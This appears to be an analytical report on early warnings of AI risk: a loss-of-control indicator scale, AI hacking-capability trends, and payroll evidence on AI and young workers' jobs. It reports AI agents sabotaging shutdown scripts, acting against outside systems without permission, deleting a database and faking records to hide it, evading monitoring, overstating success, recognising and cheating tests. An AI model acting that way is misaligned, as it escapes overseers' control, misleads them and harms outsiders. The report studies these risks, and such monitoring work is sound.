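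Either way, the canary gave no usable warning. Cremer and Whittlestone did not specify a test for any of their three milestones, so nobody could have said on a particular day that AI had passed one. The voter example has a different weakness. Companies were selling sentiment analysis well before 2021, while convincing conversation came from general language models, which reached a mass audience with ChatGPT in November 2022.

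This doesn't fairly test the whole method, because two people drew the map as an illustration and called it "far from definitive". But a full panel might have made a similar mistake, because experts asked about the limits of current methods will tend to list missing components. Much of the progress since 2021 came from training general-purpose models on a larger scale, which improved many abilities at once. A canary gives little warning when abilities arrive together, a possibility Cremer and Whittlestone raise themselves.

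### Indications and warning

The Institute for Security and Technology took its approach from intelligence agencies. During the Cold War, analysts listed the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking and watched for them. This method is called indications and warning, and the American analyst Cynthia Grabo wrote the classic handbook on it in the early 1970s.

An indicator is an item on the list, and an indication is evidence that it has occurred. For example, "the enemy moves fuel to the border" is an indicator, and a photograph of fuel trucks near the border is an indication. Keeping the two separate helps analysts avoid treating an event they fear as one they have evidence for.

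An army preparing to invade has to move troops and supplies, and analysts can study how earlier invasions began. But nobody has yet seen a full loss of control, a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead relied mainly on four closed meetings in 2025 with people from AI companies, research groups and policy organisations. They also interviewed experts and drew on two simulated crises. They propose seven indicators:

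- **Scheming:** pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs, by lying or by leaving things out.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, data, tools or human help beyond what the system is allowed.
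- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal because it produced the right results in training. For example, researchers trained a game-playing system on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and kept running right.
- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

The report then describes 11 kinds of indication from experiments and real use. It puts none of them under unauthorised resource acquisition, although GPT-4's hiring of the worker arguably belongs in that category. Yet unauthorised resource acquisition was the only indicator common to all three incidents that the institute rated in August. The earliest known part of those incidents happened in April, two months after the report came out. The list succeeded in naming the behaviour beforehand, though two months is a short lead time.

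Other indicators are broad enough to include ordinary faults. For goal misgeneralisation, the report cites a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code. Human programmers write insecure code too, so we can't infer much about loss of control from this figure without a comparable one for human-written code.

The report combines the indicators into a scale with a baseline and five warning levels:

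| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several incidents in real use; two or more indicators in one system or context; or greater frequency, sophistication or coordination |
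| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls fail, corrective measures do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but may be starting to lose that ability at Level 4. This distinction is easier to apply than most of the conditions in the table.

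### Does Level 2 fit the definitions?

The February report took no formal position on the current level. On August 6, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent incidents at Level 2. In each, agents built by OpenAI or Anthropic had acted against outside systems without permission. The institute chose Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and all three incidents involved unauthorised resource acquisition. This rated the incidents rather than the overall current level, though the overall level could hardly be lower than that of the worst recent incident.

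The written definitions could support four different ratings:

| Rating | Argument for it |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | The agents were taking part in tests |
| Level 2 | Such behaviour was rare: Anthropic found it in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500 |
| Level 3 | The institute itself found two indicators in one incident and three in another |
| Level 4 | One incident combined three indicators, and the agent invented fake identities to get malicious code approved |

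Level 3 fits best. Its conditions are joined by "and/or", so meeting one is enough, and the institute's own analysis meets the condition about two or more indicators. The incidents also followed a pattern, since the institute says all three had the same enabling conditions, including a lack of real-time monitoring. There is also some evidence that incidents are becoming more frequent. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) says one observatory recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double June's figure, though reports can also rise because more people are looking.

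Level 1 is hard to defend, because the agents affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part in any test. Level 4 is harder to judge, because its first four conditions are listed on one line, separated by semicolons, and it is unclear whether one is enough or all four must hold. If all four must hold, the incidents do not reach Level 4, because they were not widespread and the UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of harm in the case with three indicators.

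An earlier case suggests that meeting one condition should not be enough for Level 4. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database and created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count three indicators in this case, which also involved concealment and harm, so it met three of the four conditions. Yet they describe it as isolated and quickly contained. If one condition were enough, the scale would have been at Level 4 before the institute published it.

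The August analysis does not discuss Level 3's condition about two or more indicators, possibly because the summary at the front of the February report omits it. Analysts who worked from that summary could reasonably have stopped at Level 2.

The institute does not appear to have changed the rating since, even though details of many other cases involving OpenAI's agents had come out by mid-September. Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* on December 3 that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If so, an unchanged rating is weak evidence that the danger has not grown.

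### Four objections

Experts in the same field may share the same blind spots, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. Cremer and Whittlestone would invite philosophers and specialists in animal cognition as well as computer scientists, which should help, but a majority vote can still remove an arrow from the map if only one person thought of it. It would be better to keep such arrows and mark them as disputed. The institute's meetings drew mainly on people who already work on AI, and its report acknowledges that "unknown unknowns" dominate.

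An event can also happen in a way that nobody listed. A list of behaviours handles this better than a list of abilities, because breaking into a server counts however the system learned to do it. But all seven of the institute's indicators describe what AI systems do, so they could miss a passive form of loss of control that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe, in which people gradually hand over decisions and stop checking them. This could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seizing anything. Detecting it would require measuring what people do, for example by tracking the share of loan decisions or software changes that no human reviews. Even a longer list would need horizon scanning alongside it.

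Vague levels let readers choose a rating that suits them. The institute could reply that the scale doesn't need to be precise, because it is meant to help policymakers see when to pause and ask questions. It cites Britain's terrorism threat levels as a model, and those also rest on judgement. But an official body sets the British level, whereas anyone can apply the institute's table.

People already interpret the AI incidents differently. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI safety researchers have largely seen the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue their intended goals. They present their view as a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community. A scale that supports four ratings will not settle such a disagreement.

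Finally, a model's behaviour in a laboratory may not predict its behaviour in use, and tests can exaggerate a problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. When researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged the script less often, though not all of them stopped.

Tests can also miss a problem, since OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that models act covertly less often when they know someone is evaluating them. The best solution is to study real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and a similar rate for overstating success. Some of the behaviour seen in laboratories therefore occurs in real use, but this doesn't mean that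 laboratory rates predict real-world rates.

### Rewriting a vague indicator

A good indicator needs a measurable event, a date, a source and an agreed consequence. Level 3's condition that indicators "now manifest with greater frequency, sophistication, or coordination" has none of these, and nobody could say on what day it became true. One possible replacement is:

| Element | Rewritten indicator |
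|---|---|
| Event | A developer's AI agents gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation's live systems in at least 10 of every 100,000 test runs |
| Date | Each quarter from January 2027, with results due 30 days after the quarter ends |
| Source | The developer's review of its test logs, with an outside auditor checking a random sample |
| Consequence | The developer cuts internet access for its tests until the auditor confirms that live monitoring is in place |

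Like CDC's flu figures, the indicator is a rate, so running more tests does not by itself raise it. Anthropic's review gives a rough baseline of six runs in 141,006, or 4.3 per 100,000. If the true rate stayed at that level and the runs were independent, a quarter with 100,000 runs would reach 10 per 100,000 by chance only about 1% of the time.

But six is a small number, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 per 100,000. In that case, chance alone would set off the alarm nearly half the time. The runs also aren't fully independent, since one badly configured test can affect several of them. The first few quarters would therefore be most useful for measuring a baseline, as the US Air Force did with radioactivity before the first Soviet nuclear test.

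Choosing the consequence in advance matters because a company about to release a model will have an incentive to dismiss an alarm. The institute's table lists no response for any level, although the institute promises later publications on reducing the risk. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls for comprehensive emergency protocols. Some consequences should take effect well before an emergency, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the systems may already be widely used by Level 4.

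A precise threshold also gives developers a reason to search their logs less carefully, or to describe an intrusion as authorised. The auditor's random sample would make this harder. A precise threshold can also exclude serious cases. In the incident with the fake identities, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, so that attempt would not have counted as unauthorised access. Counting failed attempts would require a second indicator.

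## Measuring the growth of AI hacking ability

Evaluators can measure AI hacking ability before any AI agent breaks into an outside system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI, has tracked this ability since 2023 by giving successive models the same tasks and comparing their scores. Planners can use a steady trend to estimate how long they have to prepare, and can treat a model that scores far above the trend as a warning sign.

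### How a time horizon works

A test score means little to a planner, because 60% on an easy set of tasks is worse than 40% on a hard one. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI, proposed in March 2025 to express ability in human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. METR calculates it in four steps:

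1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates.
2. It runs each model six times on every task.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

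One way to write the curve is

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^b,

where H is the 50% time horizon, t is the length of the task and b describes how sharply success falls. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 1. On a two-hour task its odds are even. On a 30-minute task they are 4 to 1, or 80%, and on an eight-hour task 1 to 4, or 20%. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, so two reports can give very different figures for one model without disagreeing.

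A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon won't succeed half the time on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a regular employee might need much less time for the same work.

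METR's original study covered twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of 50 minutes. That 1,500-fold increase is about ten and a half doublings in six years, or one every seven months.

### Running out of long tasks

A fixed set of tasks stops being informative once models can solve nearly all of them. METR enlarged its set in January 2026 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the latest models still failed relatively few tasks in the new set. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated".

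Saturation makes the estimates imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's post from March 2026, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The set included only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at recent rates.

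The results also depend increasingly on statistical modelling choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

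### The institute's estimates for hacking

AISI applies the same method to a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, but it usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

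In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. AISI reported both figures in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had far exceeded both trends, and AISI did not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

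The fall in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months may not all be acceleration, because the estimate depends on where the trend line starts. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used METR's method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Still, the recent estimates are similar. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and AISI calculates from METR's data that horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. These estimates are not fully independent, since they all come from testing models from the same few companies, but the tasks and the people timed were largely different.

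The measurements are again weakest for the longest tasks. AISI's set had only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A model that could solve only 80% of all possible tasks of that length would still have a 26% chance of being able to solve all six if AISI chose them at random. The six successes therefore provide a lower bound on the model's ability but little information about its upper limit.

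### What a shorter doubling time does to a plan

Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks requires three doublings. The table shows how long three doublings take and how much the horizon would grow while a government spent two years passing a law.

| Doubling time | From one hour to eight hours | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | about 34 times |
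| 4 months | 12 months | 64 times |

Suppose the best model had a one-hour horizon in November 2025. An official using that month's estimate of the doubling time would expect eight-hour tasks in November 2027. The revised estimate, made three months later, would move that date up to January 2027. As in the lead-time formula for epidemics, halving the doubling time halves the warning, so a response that takes a fixed time to prepare may not be ready in time.

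AISI cautions that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law, which is fair because it extrapolates from a handful of models. Planners still have to assume some rate, and so far the slower assumptions have been less accurate. The doubling times estimated by METR (seven months) and AISI (eight months) were both too long for the period that followed, and the forecaster who wrote about Opus 4.6 had also underestimated progress. A cautious planner in early 2026 should have allowed for a doubling time shorter than the latest estimate.

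### From the first signs to Claude Mythos Preview

In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and none completed an expert-level task before April 2025. In late 2025, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the operations in a real espionage campaign. That December AISI published its first survey of AI progress, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, included the eight-month doubling time, so the trend was public by then.

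On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it gave access only to selected companies. This effort, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws in important software.

AISI tested the model that month and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. It also became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Step counts already showed before April that earlier models were getting halfway through the attack, while a count of completed attacks would have stayed at zero until then.

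By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that Mythos Preview improved without the release of a new model, so a single test at launch can soon be out of date.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its release had caused no catastrophe. Some of the comparisons that put the two models level had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had used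 tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model had improved at finding flaws than at exploiting known ones. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers. But in curl, a widely used program that many people and AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools at finding problems. On this evidence, the April result was a real jump in exploiting known flaws and perhaps a modest improvement in finding new ones.

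### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, 2026, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the cybersecurity agency heads of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected frontier AI to exceed industry's forecasts and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

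The agencies asked business leaders to install security updates faster, replace software that no longer gets updates, restrict access to important systems and rehearse for breaches. They admitted that none of this advice was new. That makes it easy to defend, because the precautions would be worth taking even if the forecast were wrong.

The forecast is almost impossible to score because it gives no probability and no event that would show the transformation had occurred, and "months" could mean two or twenty. Journalists made it more definite by reporting two claims that the published statement does not contain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away*, reported that the agencies thought dangerous models were months from public availability, and CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reported that such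 models would become broadly available within the year.

In July, AISI reported that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, a comparable model could become available to attackers between August and November 2026. It might take longer because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but the forecast gives dates that someone can check.

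### Who acted, and when the attacks rose

The companies in Project Glasswing had the most useful warning, because they received the model along with the news. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase may be due to the money Anthropic provided rather than the model's ability, but defenders benefit from the repaired flaws in either case.

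Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. A sceptic could reasonably have called the warning a false alarm at that point. On November 3 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, noting that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

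Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. If that is the event to count from, the public warnings gave these lead times:

| Warning | Published | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-month doubling time | December 2025 | about 8 months |
| AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Five Eyes statement | June 22, 2026 | about 10 weeks |

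Ten weeks is enough time to start installing updates faster, but rarely enough to replace an old system in a hospital or factory. Organisations that waited for the clearest and most official warning therefore had time only for the simplest precautions.

Many had apparently not taken even those. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers mostly combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attackers faster and more persistent, and lowered their costs.

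This only partly vindicates the warning. Attacks increased within months, and June's advice would have helped against them. But the attackers that autumn did not need a model as capable as Mythos Preview. AISI's horizon measures the longest task that the best model can complete, while the rise in attacks depended more on how cheaply criminals could get a good enough model. The gap between open and closed models, or the cost of each successful attempt, might have been a better indicator of this harm.

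### Test conditions and real attacks

The ranges that AISI used in April were easier than many real networks because they had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off security alerts. AISI acknowledged this in its report. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and it promised harder tests.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range to date, has stronger security, and its designers planted no route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so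 the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

The NCSC responded right away by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes frontier AI progress as changing the risk for all organisations. The objection that the tests were too easy is weaker than it was in April, but success on a more secure simulated network is still different from success against a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

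Zero Energy also shows how quickly a new test can become too easy. The best models now pass every time, so its full-completion rate cannot measure further improvement. Evaluators can build harder ranges, but each takes time to design, and a test gives no gradual warning if success rates jump from zero to 100% between two models.

### How much effort the tester allows

A model may also fail because the tester stopped it too soon. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported evidence that standard limits on time, steps and tokens were causing tests to understate what recent models could do. Raising these limits had seldom helped older models, which lost track of what they were doing, but newer ones keep making progress.

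AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. That is 2.8 doublings, so at 4.7 months each, an official who relied on the lower figure would be about 13 months behind. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task AISI described in May takes 12 hours. The trend for models from the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If that applied to the whole period, a doubling time of 4.7 months would become about 2.9.

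AISI set the lower limit because, without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them or compare them with older models. The limit keeps the trend measurable by understating what the models can do. The capped series is still useful for noticing a sudden change, but it is a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do now. AISI therefore tests at several budgets and reports how performance changes across them. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives a reliable picture, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones.

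### Models that recognise or cheat the test

A model that knows it is being tested could deliberately do badly, making the test falsely reassuring. AISI found in April 2026 that an agent in a sealed test environment could identify the institute by name and infer who one of its operators was, despite precautions. This shows that agents can recognise a test, but not that any have hidden their hacking ability. AISI had already run an exercise in late 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance.

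Cheating usually raises the score. A model may find the answer by a route the designers did not intend and get credit for a skill it has not shown. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR uses software and human reviewers to search its runs for cheating, then rescores the runs where reviewers confirm it. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer.

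Testing agents with internet access is itself risky. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident, reported in August, in which agents acted against real people during an evaluation. By October 1 it had added tighter internet controls and live monitoring and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but it left a gap in the country's monitoring of the fastest-improving models only weeks before attacks began to rise.

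### Models that outsiders never see

Evaluators can test only the models they have access to. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. AISI often gets access before release, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand this access and relies on the companies' goodwill. A developer could use a powerful model internally for months without AISI knowing what it can do.

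AISI took up this problem on October 12, 2026. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the models. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, says the guidance addresses gaps in both training and evaluation. AISI wants to work with companies on practices that could later become formal technical standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements.

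Cooperation may well produce better tests than compulsion, since developers know their models best. But a company has the least reason to cooperate when a result might delay a product. If a company stopped cooperating, AISI would have to wait for the public release to test its model, and would lose the lead time that early access now provides.

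## Payroll records as an early sign of AI's effect on jobs

Tests like AISI's show what AI systems can do. To learn how employers use them, researchers can look at hiring. A manager who expects software to take over routine office work can leave junior posts unfilled without dismissing anyone. Young people in jobs that AI could partly do may therefore serve as a sentinel group, as ordinary clinics do for flu.

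### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applies this idea to the United States. The Stanford economists published the first version in August 2025 and a revision a year later that includes data up to June 2026. They use "canaries" to mean people, whereas Cremer and Whittlestone used the word for AI milestones.

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million workers. The economists use only firms that appear in the data every month since January 2021, so that new ADP clients aren't mistaken for new hiring. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees.

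ADP matches each job title to a standard occupation, and the economists look up how exposed that occupation is to AI. Their main scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to assess whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model alone would be enough, and half if the model would also need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks, four of the first kind and two of the second, scores (4 + ½ × 2) ÷ 10, or 0.5. The economists divide occupations into five groups by score. Software development and customer service rank high, while construction and cleaning rank low.

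These scores describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. As a check, the economists also use Anthropic's records of how often people ask its model Claude for help with each occupation's tasks, and get similar results.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both numbers had started at 100, they would have ended at 89 and 110. The study's headline figure is 19%, the amount by which 89 falls short of 110. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

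The headline figure was 13% in August 2025 and 16% in the November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), but both came from a different calculation. By the current measure, the gap has grown by 4 percentage points since July 2025, from 15% to 19%. Comparing the current figure with the August headline would wrongly suggest growth of 6 points.

The earlier calculation compared workers within the same firm. A firm that loses customers will probably hire fewer people of every kind, and if such firms happen to employ many exposed young workers, the drop in hiring could be wrongly attributed to AI. The economists therefore adjusted for changes that affected the whole firm in each month, and tested whether employment of its exposed young workers still fell relative to that of its other young workers.

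This result weakened when the economists applied their original method to the extended and corrected data. The fall for the most exposed group was less than half what they had first reported, and could be due to chance. The fall for the next group persisted, at about 12%. The new headline figure requires fewer modelling choices, but it does not adjust for problems at particular firms.

### Why payroll records can show it first

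Official US statistics are poorly suited to tracking young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Some don't record both age and occupation, and the monthly household survey that does reaches too few people in each combination. The margin of error on a change between two random samples of n people is roughly 2 × √(2 ÷ n). If a survey reached 1,000 exposed young workers each time, it could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 9%. With 200,000, the limit would be about 0.6%. But the firms that use ADP for payroll are not a random sample, so the real error in ADP's data could be larger.

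The larger American Community Survey is annual, and when the economists compared it with their own data in August 2026, they could use it only up to 2024. Official job totals come out monthly, but statisticians revise them. According to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), the October report raised the previous two months' figures by a combined 84,000 jobs.

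Other researchers later found similar patterns. In March 2026 the San Francisco Fed's research site listed a Dallas Fed paper, *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), which found some link between AI exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers. In November *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reported that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. The payroll study was about seven months ahead of the first paper and fifteen months ahead of the second. It could have come out earlier still, since the gap had been growing for more than two years before anyone published it.

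### How a fall in hiring stays hidden

Suppose a country has a million jobs, and young workers in occupations exposed to AI hold 40,000 of them. Each month 2.5% of these young workers quit, move to other work or grow too old for the group, and employers hire 1,000 replacements. Then employers cut that hiring by a fifth, to 800 a month, but dismiss nobody. The other 960,000 jobs grow by 1% a year.

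After t months, the number of young workers in exposed jobs is

32,000 + 8,000 × 0.975^t.

| Months after the cut | Young workers in exposed jobs | All jobs | All jobs without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 12 | 37,900 | 1,007,500 | 1,009,600 |
| 24 | 36,400 | 1,015,700 | 1,019,300 |
| 36 | 35,200 | 1,024,300 | 1,029,100 |

Total employment never falls, but after a year it is 0.2% lower than it would otherwise have been, and after three years it is still less than 0.5% lower. An economist could easily attribute a gap that small to an ordinary slowdown. The number of exposed young workers falls by 5% in the first year. Layoffs give no warning, but hiring falls by 20% in the first month, which makes it the earliest sign.

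Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young workers left jobs exposed to AI had fallen since 2022, at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. The gap in employment between these two groups of jobs came from hiring. Kaymak likewise found that unemployed people in exposed occupations were taking longer to find work, but that workers were not losing jobs any faster.

### Rival explanations

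The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points from March 2022 to the summer of 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, think this is the most plausible cause of young workers' job troubles. They argue that employment in occupations exposed to AI began falling months before ChatGPT was released, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

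*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replies that interest rates affect employment generally but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. After adjusting for this sensitivity, the fall in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed was still about 18 percentage points. But the paper's measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. The better evidence is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

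The gap barely changes when the economists leave out technology firms or computer occupations. This suggests that it isn't solely the result of technology companies hiring heavily during the pandemic and then cutting back.

**Taxes.** From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it. This made programmers more expensive to employ. The change would mostly affect the same firms and occupations, so the same test is also evidence against this explanation.

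**Earlier trends.** Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, and this reversal was complete by November 2022. It explains the early downturn that the Google economists noticed, but about 17 points remain unexplained.

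Jobs exposed to AI usually require a degree, and graduates' prospects were already getting worse. Research by Cline and Kaymak, summarised by the education group All4Ed (2026), found a decades-long decline in the rate at which young graduates find jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point fall shrinks to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

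It is unclear whether to adjust for education. Adjusting removes part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, but not adjusting wrongly attributes harm to AI if something else is hurting graduates. Graduates' problems alone can't explain the divergence, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see it in occupations with few graduates. Dominski and Lee, in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, since updated), estimate that employment of young people without degrees fell by about 15% between early 2023 and early 2026 in the most exposed quarter of occupations, and rose by about 2% in the least exposed.

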